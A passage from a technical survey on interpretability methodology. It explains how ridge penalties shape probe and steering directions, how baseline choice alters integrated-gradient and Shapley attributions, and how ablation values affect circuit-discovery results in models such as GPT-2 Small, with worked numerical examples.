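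Detection worked best with α near τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a much larger penalty, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at α = τ changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Its cosine similarity with δ was only 0.25 to 0.46 in the reported cases, and the limit on side effects allowed steering only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong along it as along δ.

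The exact optimum for steering is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference of means, but the probes had used longer stretches of the reviews than the steering prompts contained. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in the Llama and Gemma models and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The best penalty was still larger for steering than for detection, and this order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

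The probe's formula doesn't determine which direction will steer best, because that depends on what later layers do. If the next layer in the example uses only the first activation, a push of length 1 along δ changes its input by 1, while an equal push along (1, −0.9) changes it by 0.74. But if the next layer subtracts 0.9 of the second activation from the first, the push along (1, −0.9) changes the result by 1.35, against 1 for δ. So the difference of means describes how the classes differ, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best direction for steering. The experiments suggest that it is usually the better starting point of the two ends of the regularisation range.

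### More than a guard against overfitting

With few examples, the penalty guards against overfitting. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, then along some directions the examples within each class don't vary. As the penalty goes to zero, the probe uses only the part of δ in those directions, although new examples would vary there too. One objection is that preventing overfitting is all the penalty does, so the unpenalised direction is the true answer and the others are compromises forced by limited data.

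Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this problem with probes that predict a number instead of a class. Along each independent direction of the data, the probe's weight is

$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along it, $n$ is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on the total error. Sampling noise gives even an irrelevant direction a small covariance with the target. With 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, a quiet direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically get a weight of about 1.1 without a penalty. At λ = 10,000, the weight falls to about 0.00009.

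The researchers used the same numbers of examples and the same penalty to look for the direction that represents a person's birth year in Llama 2 7B. They then swapped the activations along that direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. Swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as making no swap, while the penalised probe's direction gave 7.1. A direction trained on the results of such swaps gave 6.4. The unpenalised probe also predicted new people's birth years less accurately, with an error of 0.38 against 0.28 for the penalised probe, so overfitting could explain much of the difference.

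Emneby and colleagues used a small transformer trained on sequences built from three symbols. They fitted the probes to every sequence up to eight symbols long, weighted by its exact probability, so there was no sampling noise to overfit. The unpenalised probe recovered the quantity that determines the best prediction about 40 times more accurately than the penalised one, but steering with it left an error more than 100 times larger.

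This example is extreme, because over 90% of the unpenalised probe's weight lay on a direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, small enough that rounding errors may be involved. Steering along such a direction also involves very small pushes, since large weights imply that a tiny change should be enough, so the result doesn't show that the network would ignore a larger push. But the main point doesn't depend on this experiment, because the derivation also holds when Σ and δ are exact population values. Even with unlimited data, α = 0 and α = 1 in the two-activation example give directions 18 degrees apart. With that much data, the best penalty would be zero if the only aim were to detect the concept in similar data.

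Whether the penalty is a target setting under the limit test depends on how the analyst defines its strength. If the penalty is weighted by α and added to the average error, as in the derivation, α stays the same as examples are added, so the penalty is a target setting. If the analyst instead adds the penalty to the total error with a fixed weight λ, then α = λ/n for n examples, and the penalty's effect fades as n grows. In the two-activation example, λ = 1,000 gives the direction (1, −0.45) with 1,000 examples but about (1, −0.89) with 100,000. Two analysts who report the same λ but use different numbers of examples could therefore be using quite different directions.

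The same penalty can also have different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker found that τ was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. With a penalty of 1, the probe would return nearly the difference of means in Llama, but the penalty would have little effect in most directions in Gemma. Rescaling individual activations before training also changes the probe's direction, because the penalty applies equally to all weights, whatever their units.

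Researchers often choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy, but accuracy may reveal little about the direction. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty setting 10,000-fold in a probe for hallucinations, and the area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.8%. The paper takes this as evidence of a robust direction, but in *AxBench*, directions with nearly equal detection scores differed greatly in their effect on behaviour. *RAPTOR* (2026) tunes the penalty for probes meant for steering, and notes that it affects the stability of the direction as well as accuracy. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention rather than by accuracy. Choosing this way makes their successful steering partly a result of selection, though they had only about a dozen candidates.

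*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) gives the opposite advice for steering a model that generates molecules. It recommends unpenalised regression because the ridge penalty "is not geometrically neutral" and may rotate the direction. The derivation confirms the rotation but doesn't show that the unrotated direction steers better. The choice may matter less in that model, a variational autoencoder, because training encourages its internal coordinates to be uncorrelated and equally variable. If Σ were exactly a multiple of the identity matrix, every penalty would give the direction δ.

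## Attribution baselines: compared with what?

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations over many inputs, while attribution methods score the parts of a single input, such as pixels or words. Many attribution methods compare that input with a second one, the baseline, which is meant to lack whatever the analyst wants to explain. The analyst chooses the baseline, and the scores usually depend on that choice.

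### Integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient at the input, but this can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved:

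$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;b) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

By the chain rule, adding up these terms over all features gives the rate at which $f$ changes along the line. The attributions therefore sum to the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x;b) = f(x) - f(b).$$

This property is called completeness. It fixes the sum of the attributions for a given baseline, but changing the baseline can change both the sum and how it is divided among the features.

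Take $f = x_1x_2$, the area of a rectangle, at the input (2, 3). The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $(x_2 + b_2)/2$ along the line, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1).$$

| Baseline | Attributions | Sum | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 | The rectangle against a single point |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 5 | The rectangle against a unit square |
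| (2, 0) | (0, 6) | 6 | The rectangle against one of equal width and no height |

All three rows are exact. In the last row, the width gets no credit because the input and the baseline have the same width. A baseline of (3, 1) gives (−2, 5), where the width's contribution is negative because the input is narrower than the baseline, which reduces the area. An analyst could therefore report that the width contributes 3, 2, 0 or −2, depending on the baseline.

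Computers approximate the integral by adding gradients at evenly spaced points. For the baseline (0, 0), the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use gives 3.15 for each side with 20 points and 3.01 with 300. The number of points is an estimation setting, and the baseline is a target setting. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ and using more points if they don't. This check can reveal a poor approximation but not an unsuitable baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

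The straight line is also a choice. If the path from (0, 0) increases the width first and then the height, the area stays at zero until the height starts to grow, so the attributions are (0, 6). Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. These axioms help justify the path, but not the choice of baseline.

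### Converting between baselines

For a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + c$, the gradient is the same everywhere and the attribution is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Changing the baseline from $b$ to $b'$ changes the attribution by

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;b') - \mathrm{IG}_i(x;b) = w_i(b_i - b'_i).$$

The input $x$ no longer appears, so adding one fixed correction per feature converts every input's attributions exactly from one baseline to the other. Suppose a lender scores applicants by twice their income minus their debt, and one applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 4. Against a baseline of zero, the attributions are 6 for income and −4 for debt. Against an average applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, they are −4 and −3. The corrections are −10 for income and +1 for debt, whoever the applicant is. This applicant's income raises the score compared with having no income but lowers it compared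 with having the average income, so even for this linear score the sign of an attribution depends on the baseline.

The same argument works for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, because the attribution is then $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$. It fails when features interact. For the product, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the first attribution by $(x_1 - x_2 - 1)/2$, which depends on the input. A reader also can't work out the change from the attributions alone. At the input (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the linear function $1.5x_1 + x_2$ gives (3, 3), the same as the product. With a baseline of (1, 1), it gives (1.5, 2), while the product gives (2, 3). A reader who has only a published heatmap from a neural network therefore can't convert it to another baseline.

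### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for image networks. A black pixel in the input then has $x_i - b_i = 0$ and receives no attribution, however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found that attributions for a picture of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A white baseline would have the same problem with white pixels. They also describe a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. A zero baseline would give this reading no importance, even if the model predicted a high risk because of it.

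Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives, each of which represents missing information differently:

- The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value. No pixel gets a zero difference, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image.
- A blurred copy removes fine detail, so the attributions favour pixels that differ from their neighbours.
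- Random noise, either uniform or centred on the image, favours no single colour. In any one sample, though, some pixels will match the input by chance.
- Images from the training data represent what the network usually sees. Averaging the attributions over many of them is called expected gradients.

Averaging attributions over many baselines is different from using the average baseline. For the product, if half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (4, 4), the average attributions are (−2, 0), whereas the average baseline, (2, 2), gives (0, 2). Averaging over a distribution also takes more samples to converge than using a single baseline, so the choice affects the noise in the estimate as well as the quantity being estimated.

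Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by replacing the most highly attributed pixels in 1,000 images that a network had classified correctly. The better a baseline ranks the pixels, the faster the network's score should fall. Uniform noise and training images did well as baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred, which suggests that the test may favour a baseline that resembles the replacement. When the test instead replaced a square around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random attribution scores.

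Judging the maps by eye is no safer. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, each with a corner patch that encoded the answer. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced maps that traced the digits. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the network was using. They did not conclude which baseline was best.

### Absent inputs in Shapley values

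Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide an output among features by adding the features one at a time and averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for computing them. Most networks can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst must decide what value to use in its place. If a single baseline supplies the missing values, Shapley values for the product equal the integrated gradients, because both average the same two side lengths. The methods can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value gives each number half.

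Analysts often average over a dataset instead. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two ways to do this. If $S$ is the set of features present and $\bar S$ is the rest, the value of having only $S$ is

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

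The marginal version draws values for the missing features without regard to the features present, while the conditional version draws only values that plausibly occur with them. When the reference is the whole dataset, the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ widely. Let $f = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$, and let the two features be Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At the input (2, 2), the marginal values are (2, 0). For the conditional values, the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 2$ is 1.8, so $x_2$ contributes 1.8 when added first and nothing when added second. Averaging the two orders gives (1.1, 0.9), so nearly half the credit goes to the ignored feature.

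Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs the marginal version, because the conditional version could credit a postcode just for predicting income. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease may prefer the conditional version. Probing raises much the same issue, since a network may contain information it doesn't use.

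The marginal version may use unrealistic inputs. For example, it may combine $x_1 = 2$ with $x_2 = -1$, which is more than six standard deviations from the value predicted from $x_1$. This doesn't matter when the model ignores $x_2$, but a neural network's output on such an unfamiliar combination may reveal little about its normal behaviour. For questions about the network itself, marginal values still seem the better choice, provided the analyst checks how much they depend on unrealistic inputs.

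Neither version solves the separate problem of ranking nearly interchangeable features. If equally accurate models can rely on either of two correlated features, the features' ranking may reverse from one model to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that conditional values also have this problem when the two features play symmetric causal roles, although these values can help when the features' effects differ.

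### Healthy counterfactuals in medicine

In some medical images, darkness or a low reading indicates disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore propose using a healthy version of the patient's image, called a counterfactual, as the baseline. They say the baseline should be a plausible medical image, close to the original, in which the classifier finds little evidence of disease.

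They support the proposal with two propositions. Their perfect counterfactual, $\mathrm{CF}^*$, receives a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction. The first proposition is that integrated gradients then assigns zero to every other feature. This follows at once from the factor $x_i - b_i$, which is zero wherever the two images agree. The second concerns imperfect baselines:

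$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b) - \mathrm{IG}(x;\mathrm{CF}^*)\rVert \le \left(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x-\mathrm{CF}^*\rVert + G\right)\lVert b-\mathrm{CF}^*\rVert.$$

Here $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes and $G$ bounds its size. The $L$ term accounts for the change in the gradients along the path, and the $G$ term accounts for the change in the distance each feature moves.

A baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual therefore has a smaller maximum error, but its actual error may be larger than that of a more distant baseline. In the product example, suppose the perfect counterfactual is (2, 0), which gives attributions (0, 6). The baseline (2, 1) is 1 unit away but gives (0, 4), while the baseline (0, −3) is 3.6 units away and gives the same attributions as the perfect counterfactual.

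Geiger and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of pressure during swallowing, chest X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs, and brain scans with tumours. They generated counterfactuals in two ways. One method compressed each image into a short code and adjusted the code until the classifier labelled the decoded image healthy. The other added noise to the image, then removed the noise with a diffusion model steered towards healthy images. The table shows the average share of attribution outside the regions annotated as diseased, across 80 swallowing recordings, 263 X-rays and 277 brain scans.

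| Baseline | Swallowing | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 healthy training images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual, adjusted code | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Counterfactuals did best overall, though most of the attribution still fell outside the annotated regions. The gain was small on the X-rays, possibly because the generated images were still far from healthy ones. By one measure, the diseased X-rays were 414 units from real healthy X-rays, and the counterfactuals were still 348 or 388 units away. In a separate experiment, the researchers added artificial tumours to healthy brain scans, so the original scans were exact counterfactuals. As the baseline moved away from the original scan, the attributions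 gradually matched the tumour less well.

These scores measure agreement with medical annotations, but Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also use information elsewhere in the image. When they kept only the attributions inside the annotated regions and removed the highest-scoring pixels, the classifier's confidence did not consistently fall faster than with other maps. They could not tell whether the classifier was using other regions or reacting to the unnatural replacements.

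Choosing the ideal counterfactual also requires assuming part of the answer. If a classifier detects disease partly from a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, a baseline that changes only the diseased tissue leaves the label in place. The label then gets no attribution, so someone looking for such shortcuts would need a different baseline. More than one minimal change may also make the prediction neutral. In the product example, both (2, 0) and (0, 3) reduce the output to zero by changing a single feature, but they give attributions of (0, 6) and (6, 0), respectively. A healthy counterfactual is a sensible baseline for asking why a scan looks diseased instead of healthy, but a doctor deciding between two diseases would need a counterfactual with the other disease.

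### Impossibility results

People often want to learn from an attribution how the model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method satisfying both completeness and linearity can guarantee this. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties.

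With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x) - f(b)$. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The functions $x^2$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so both get an attribution of 1, but their slopes at the input are 2 and −1. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem extends this to any number of features and any two local behaviours that the user wants to tell apart. Any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them has a lowest probability of recognising each behaviour across all the models that show it. These two lowest probabilities add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves. The proof keeps a model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value.

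This assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

This is a worst-case result, so trained networks could behave better on average. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether they do on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For integrated gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum, but both were often near guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad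 and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

One could reply that the attributions were correct but users applied them to the wrong question. In the one-feature example, both functions rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. The theorem would then show that these methods measure a contrast with the baseline, which differs from local behaviour. I see no conflict between this reply and the theorem, but people do use attributions to infer local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit.

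Someone with a local question can answer it by testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

Assumptions of this kind can also make explanations more useful. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are informative about functions with small gradients and low curvature, but not about differentiable functions in general. Developers could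 therefore make explanations more informative by disclosing such limits on their models, or by showing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

### The search for a neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that most deep networks have a natural baseline, an input that gets a neutral prediction. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines a baseline as an uninformative input with a score near zero. When the baseline's score is zero, the attributions add up to the output itself, which makes them easier to read.

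But a neutral score doesn't determine how the output is divided among the inputs. In the product example, any baseline with zero width or zero height has an area of zero. The baseline (0, 3) gives attributions of (6, 0), (0, 0) gives (3, 3), and (2, 0) gives (0, 6), with each pair of attributions adding up to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues recognised that a near-zero score was not enough, since tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero. They also required the baseline to have no signal at all, but acknowledged that both black images and noise meet this requirement.

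Choosing a baseline is harder for text because there is no obvious blank word. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledged that it isn't a valid input, but argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token, and the average embedding. It also describes a version that measures what each word adds to its context by masking one word at a time and leaving the rest of the sentence in place.

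Some recent attribution methods for large language models use a baseline, and others do not. *GrAInS* (2025) reports that integrated gradients, which uses one, gave more reliable attributions than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) needs no baseline because it measures how strongly a small change to each token could affect the prediction, so its results describe only small changes around the actual input. In tests that ablated tokens, two versions of the method outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

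Models trained to fill in masked text have a better candidate for a neutral baseline, because they have learned to treat the mask as missing information. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies such models, which generate text by gradually replacing masks with words. Its baseline masks the whole prompt, so the attributions add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. A negative score means that a token works against the output being explained. This baseline suits only questions about the effect of having the prompt at all. Someone who wants to know why one wording of a prompt works better than another should use the other wording as the baseline.

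Analysts sometimes leave the choice of baseline to their software. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attributions with brain recordings, uses a library's default baseline for integrated gradients. For a related method, it replaces every token's ID with 0. ID 0 belongs to whichever token comes first in a model's vocabulary, so the baseline can differ between models.

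## Ablation values and other choices in circuit discovery

Analysts choose a baseline to stand in for an input they want to treat as missing. Researchers make a similar choice when they remove a component inside a network to learn what it does, because they have to replace its activation with something. This replacement, called the ablation value, matters especially in circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour.

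In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Every component reads the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so researchers can draw the network as a graph with edges from each component to the later ones. A circuit is a subset of these edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in one common version of the graph. Its most studied task is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to" with "Tom".

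ACDC, a search method from 2023, ablates edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if the model's output changes by less than a threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. Both methods need an ablation value, and so do the tests researchers later run on the circuit.

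### What each ablation value removes

Researchers commonly use four kinds of replacement:

- Zero ablation removes everything, including any constant part of the activation.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a chosen set of prompts. It removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt. If that prompt is a matched copy of the original with one detail changed, only the effect of that detail disappears.
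- Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least, so it removes only what no constant can supply.

Suppose a component's activation is 5 plus a signal that is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest. In one network, later layers subtract 5, so the output is the signal. In another, they also square the result, so the output is always 1. The table shows the average squared change in the output when an analyst ablates the component.

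| Replacement | Output is the signal | Output is the signal squared |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 576 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Activation from a prompt with the opposite signal | 4 | 0 |
| Activation from a prompt with the same signal | 0 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, zero ablation gives a score of 26, of which 25 comes from removing the constant and 1 from removing the signal. The choice of ablation value can change which component looks most important. Suppose a second component adds 3 or −3 to the output with equal probability, so that it scores 9 under both zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation ranks the first component higher (26 to 9), while mean ablation ranks the second higher (9 to 1).

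In the second network, replacing the component's value with its mean, 5, does worse than using its value from a random prompt, because the component never takes the mean value. Replacing it with a constant 4 or 6 leaves the output unchanged, so by that standard the network doesn't need the component. Using more prompts would not make any of these scores agree, so the ablation value is a target setting.

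A matched prompt also has to differ from the original in the feature being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and then swapping in activations from the same question about Joe Biden. This can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that makes the model answer with a country, since the answer to both prompts is a country.

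### The least damaging constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that most ablation values mix two kinds of damage. Ablation deletes information the model needs, and the replacement value can also give later layers false information, an effect they call spoofing. When the model's output is the signal itself, replacing the activation with one from a random prompt gives a damage score of 2. Half of this comes from deleting the signal, which is unavoidable, and half from inserting a false one.

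They proved that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. The theorem doesn't cover matched prompts, because they depend on the input. In the table, a prompt with the same signal scores 0, below the best constant's 1, because it restores the deleted information.

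On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the best constant, did 11.1% as much damage for the median component as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Li and Janson also searched for circuits of 1,000 edges. The circuits they found with optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than those found with mean ablation and 32% lower loss than those found with matched prompts.

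They regard optimal ablation as the one correct way to measure how well the model could perform without a component. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but analysts may have other questions. Suppose a head signals that the next word is a name. In the indirect-object task, the correct next word is always a name, so a constant can supply the same information and the head scores zero. An explanation of how the model produces a name at all would still have to include that head.

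The best constant also has to be searched for. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The number of steps is an estimation setting, provided the search doesn't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

### Removing and restoring

An analyst can insert activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to see what breaks the behaviour, or insert normal activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B. If the model needs both, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Restoring one is sufficient when the model needs only A or B, but then removing one has no effect. The second case resembles the backup heads in real models, which take over part of the work when another head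 fails.

Scores for whole circuits differ in the same way. Sufficiency measures how well the model performs when the analyst keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. Comprehensiveness measures how much performance falls when the analyst ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. The smallest circuit with a perfect score depends on which of these the analyst uses:

| How the model uses A and B | Smallest sufficient circuit | Smallest comprehensive circuit |
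|---|---|---|
| It needs both | A and B | A or B alone |
| Either is enough | A or B alone | A and B |

The two scores also diverge in real models. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that one set of attention heads in a Llama model preserved much of the model's accuracy when kept alone under zero ablation, but removing the set did much less harm than removing the paper's main circuit. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate what the set does, or that ablating the other heads removes interference.

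Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared a ranking of heads based on single-head ablation with one that takes the ablation of other heads into account. It scored the rankings by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For backup heads in GPT-2 Small, the single-head ranking scored from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. The conditional ranking scored from 0.941 to 0.974 across all four ablation values tested, so the method better suited to finding backup heads was also less sensitive to the choice of ablation value.

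### One circuit, many scores

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared several of these choices, including resampling and added noise. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied a larger set in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had used the same ablation procedure. For example, the studies differed in whether they ablated components or edges, and in whether they did so at every word or only at certain positions.

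Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit for the indirect-object task. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. Scores were substantially higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of components, and lower when they resampled instead of averaging or ablated at every word. The version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific words, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

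Some of these differences come from estimation. The score rose as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to compute the mean activation, which becomes more stable as prompts are added. Other differences would remain with any amount of data, such as the one between averaging before computing the percentage and averaging afterward. Suppose the full model scores the correct name above the wrong one by 1 on one prompt and by 4 on another, while the circuit does so by 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if the analyst averages first. Computing a percentage for each prompt instead gives 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%.

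Miller and colleagues tested whether the ablation value changes the correct circuit as well as its score. They used tiny transformers whose weights come from a written program, so that the algorithm is known. One program computes the proportion of letters so far that are an "x". It uses an edge that carries only each letter's position in the text. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact, whereas zero ablation destroys it. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

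An earlier study's search methods seemed to make mistakes because the study searched for circuits with resample ablation but compared them with the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation value for the search and the reference circuit, and ablated edges throughout, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the indirect-object task, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to assume that the model will output one.

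### When the ablation value matters less

Changing the ablation value doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks and five language models. With zero ablation, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. With mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 36.1 points, so the contrast remained.

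For circuits of heads and blocks, the losses of accuracy under the two ablation values had a correlation of 0.97. The neuron results varied more. In one Llama model, for circuits found with one of the two attribution methods, the accuracy lost beyond that from removing random neurons fell from 49% to 36% of the model's original accuracy. The choice of attribution method made a larger difference to the circuits themselves. The overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task averaged 23%, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. (Overlap here and below means the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.)

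The ablation value may matter more when the analyst ablates most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for a task involving Python documentation by using matched prompts to ablate everything outside the circuit. With mean ablation instead, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored zero, but one in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92. These results are consistent with sensitivity growing as more edges are ablated, as are the steadier results of Li and Subramani, who removed only a small part of each model.

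### Variation from the prompts and the search

Even with fixed settings, the circuits researchers find vary with the prompts they sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define an edge's importance as its average effect over all the prompts and corrupted versions of interest. When they computed exact effects for GPT-2 Small, an edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Gradient-based estimates were noisier, with standard deviations often larger than the mean.

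When they resampled the prompts and repeated the search 100 times, the resulting circuits overlapped by an average of 56% across three models and three tasks. They suggest 80% overlap as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Using more prompts should reduce this variation, at least where it comes from noise in the average effects.

Other variation comes from settings that change what is being measured. Méloux and colleagues point out that when analysts corrupt a prompt by adding noise, the amount of noise determines whether they are testing which components respond to small changes or to large ones. They also compared two searches on a Llama model, one with mean ablation and summed scores, the other with matched prompts and median scores. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and almost the same error, but shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086).

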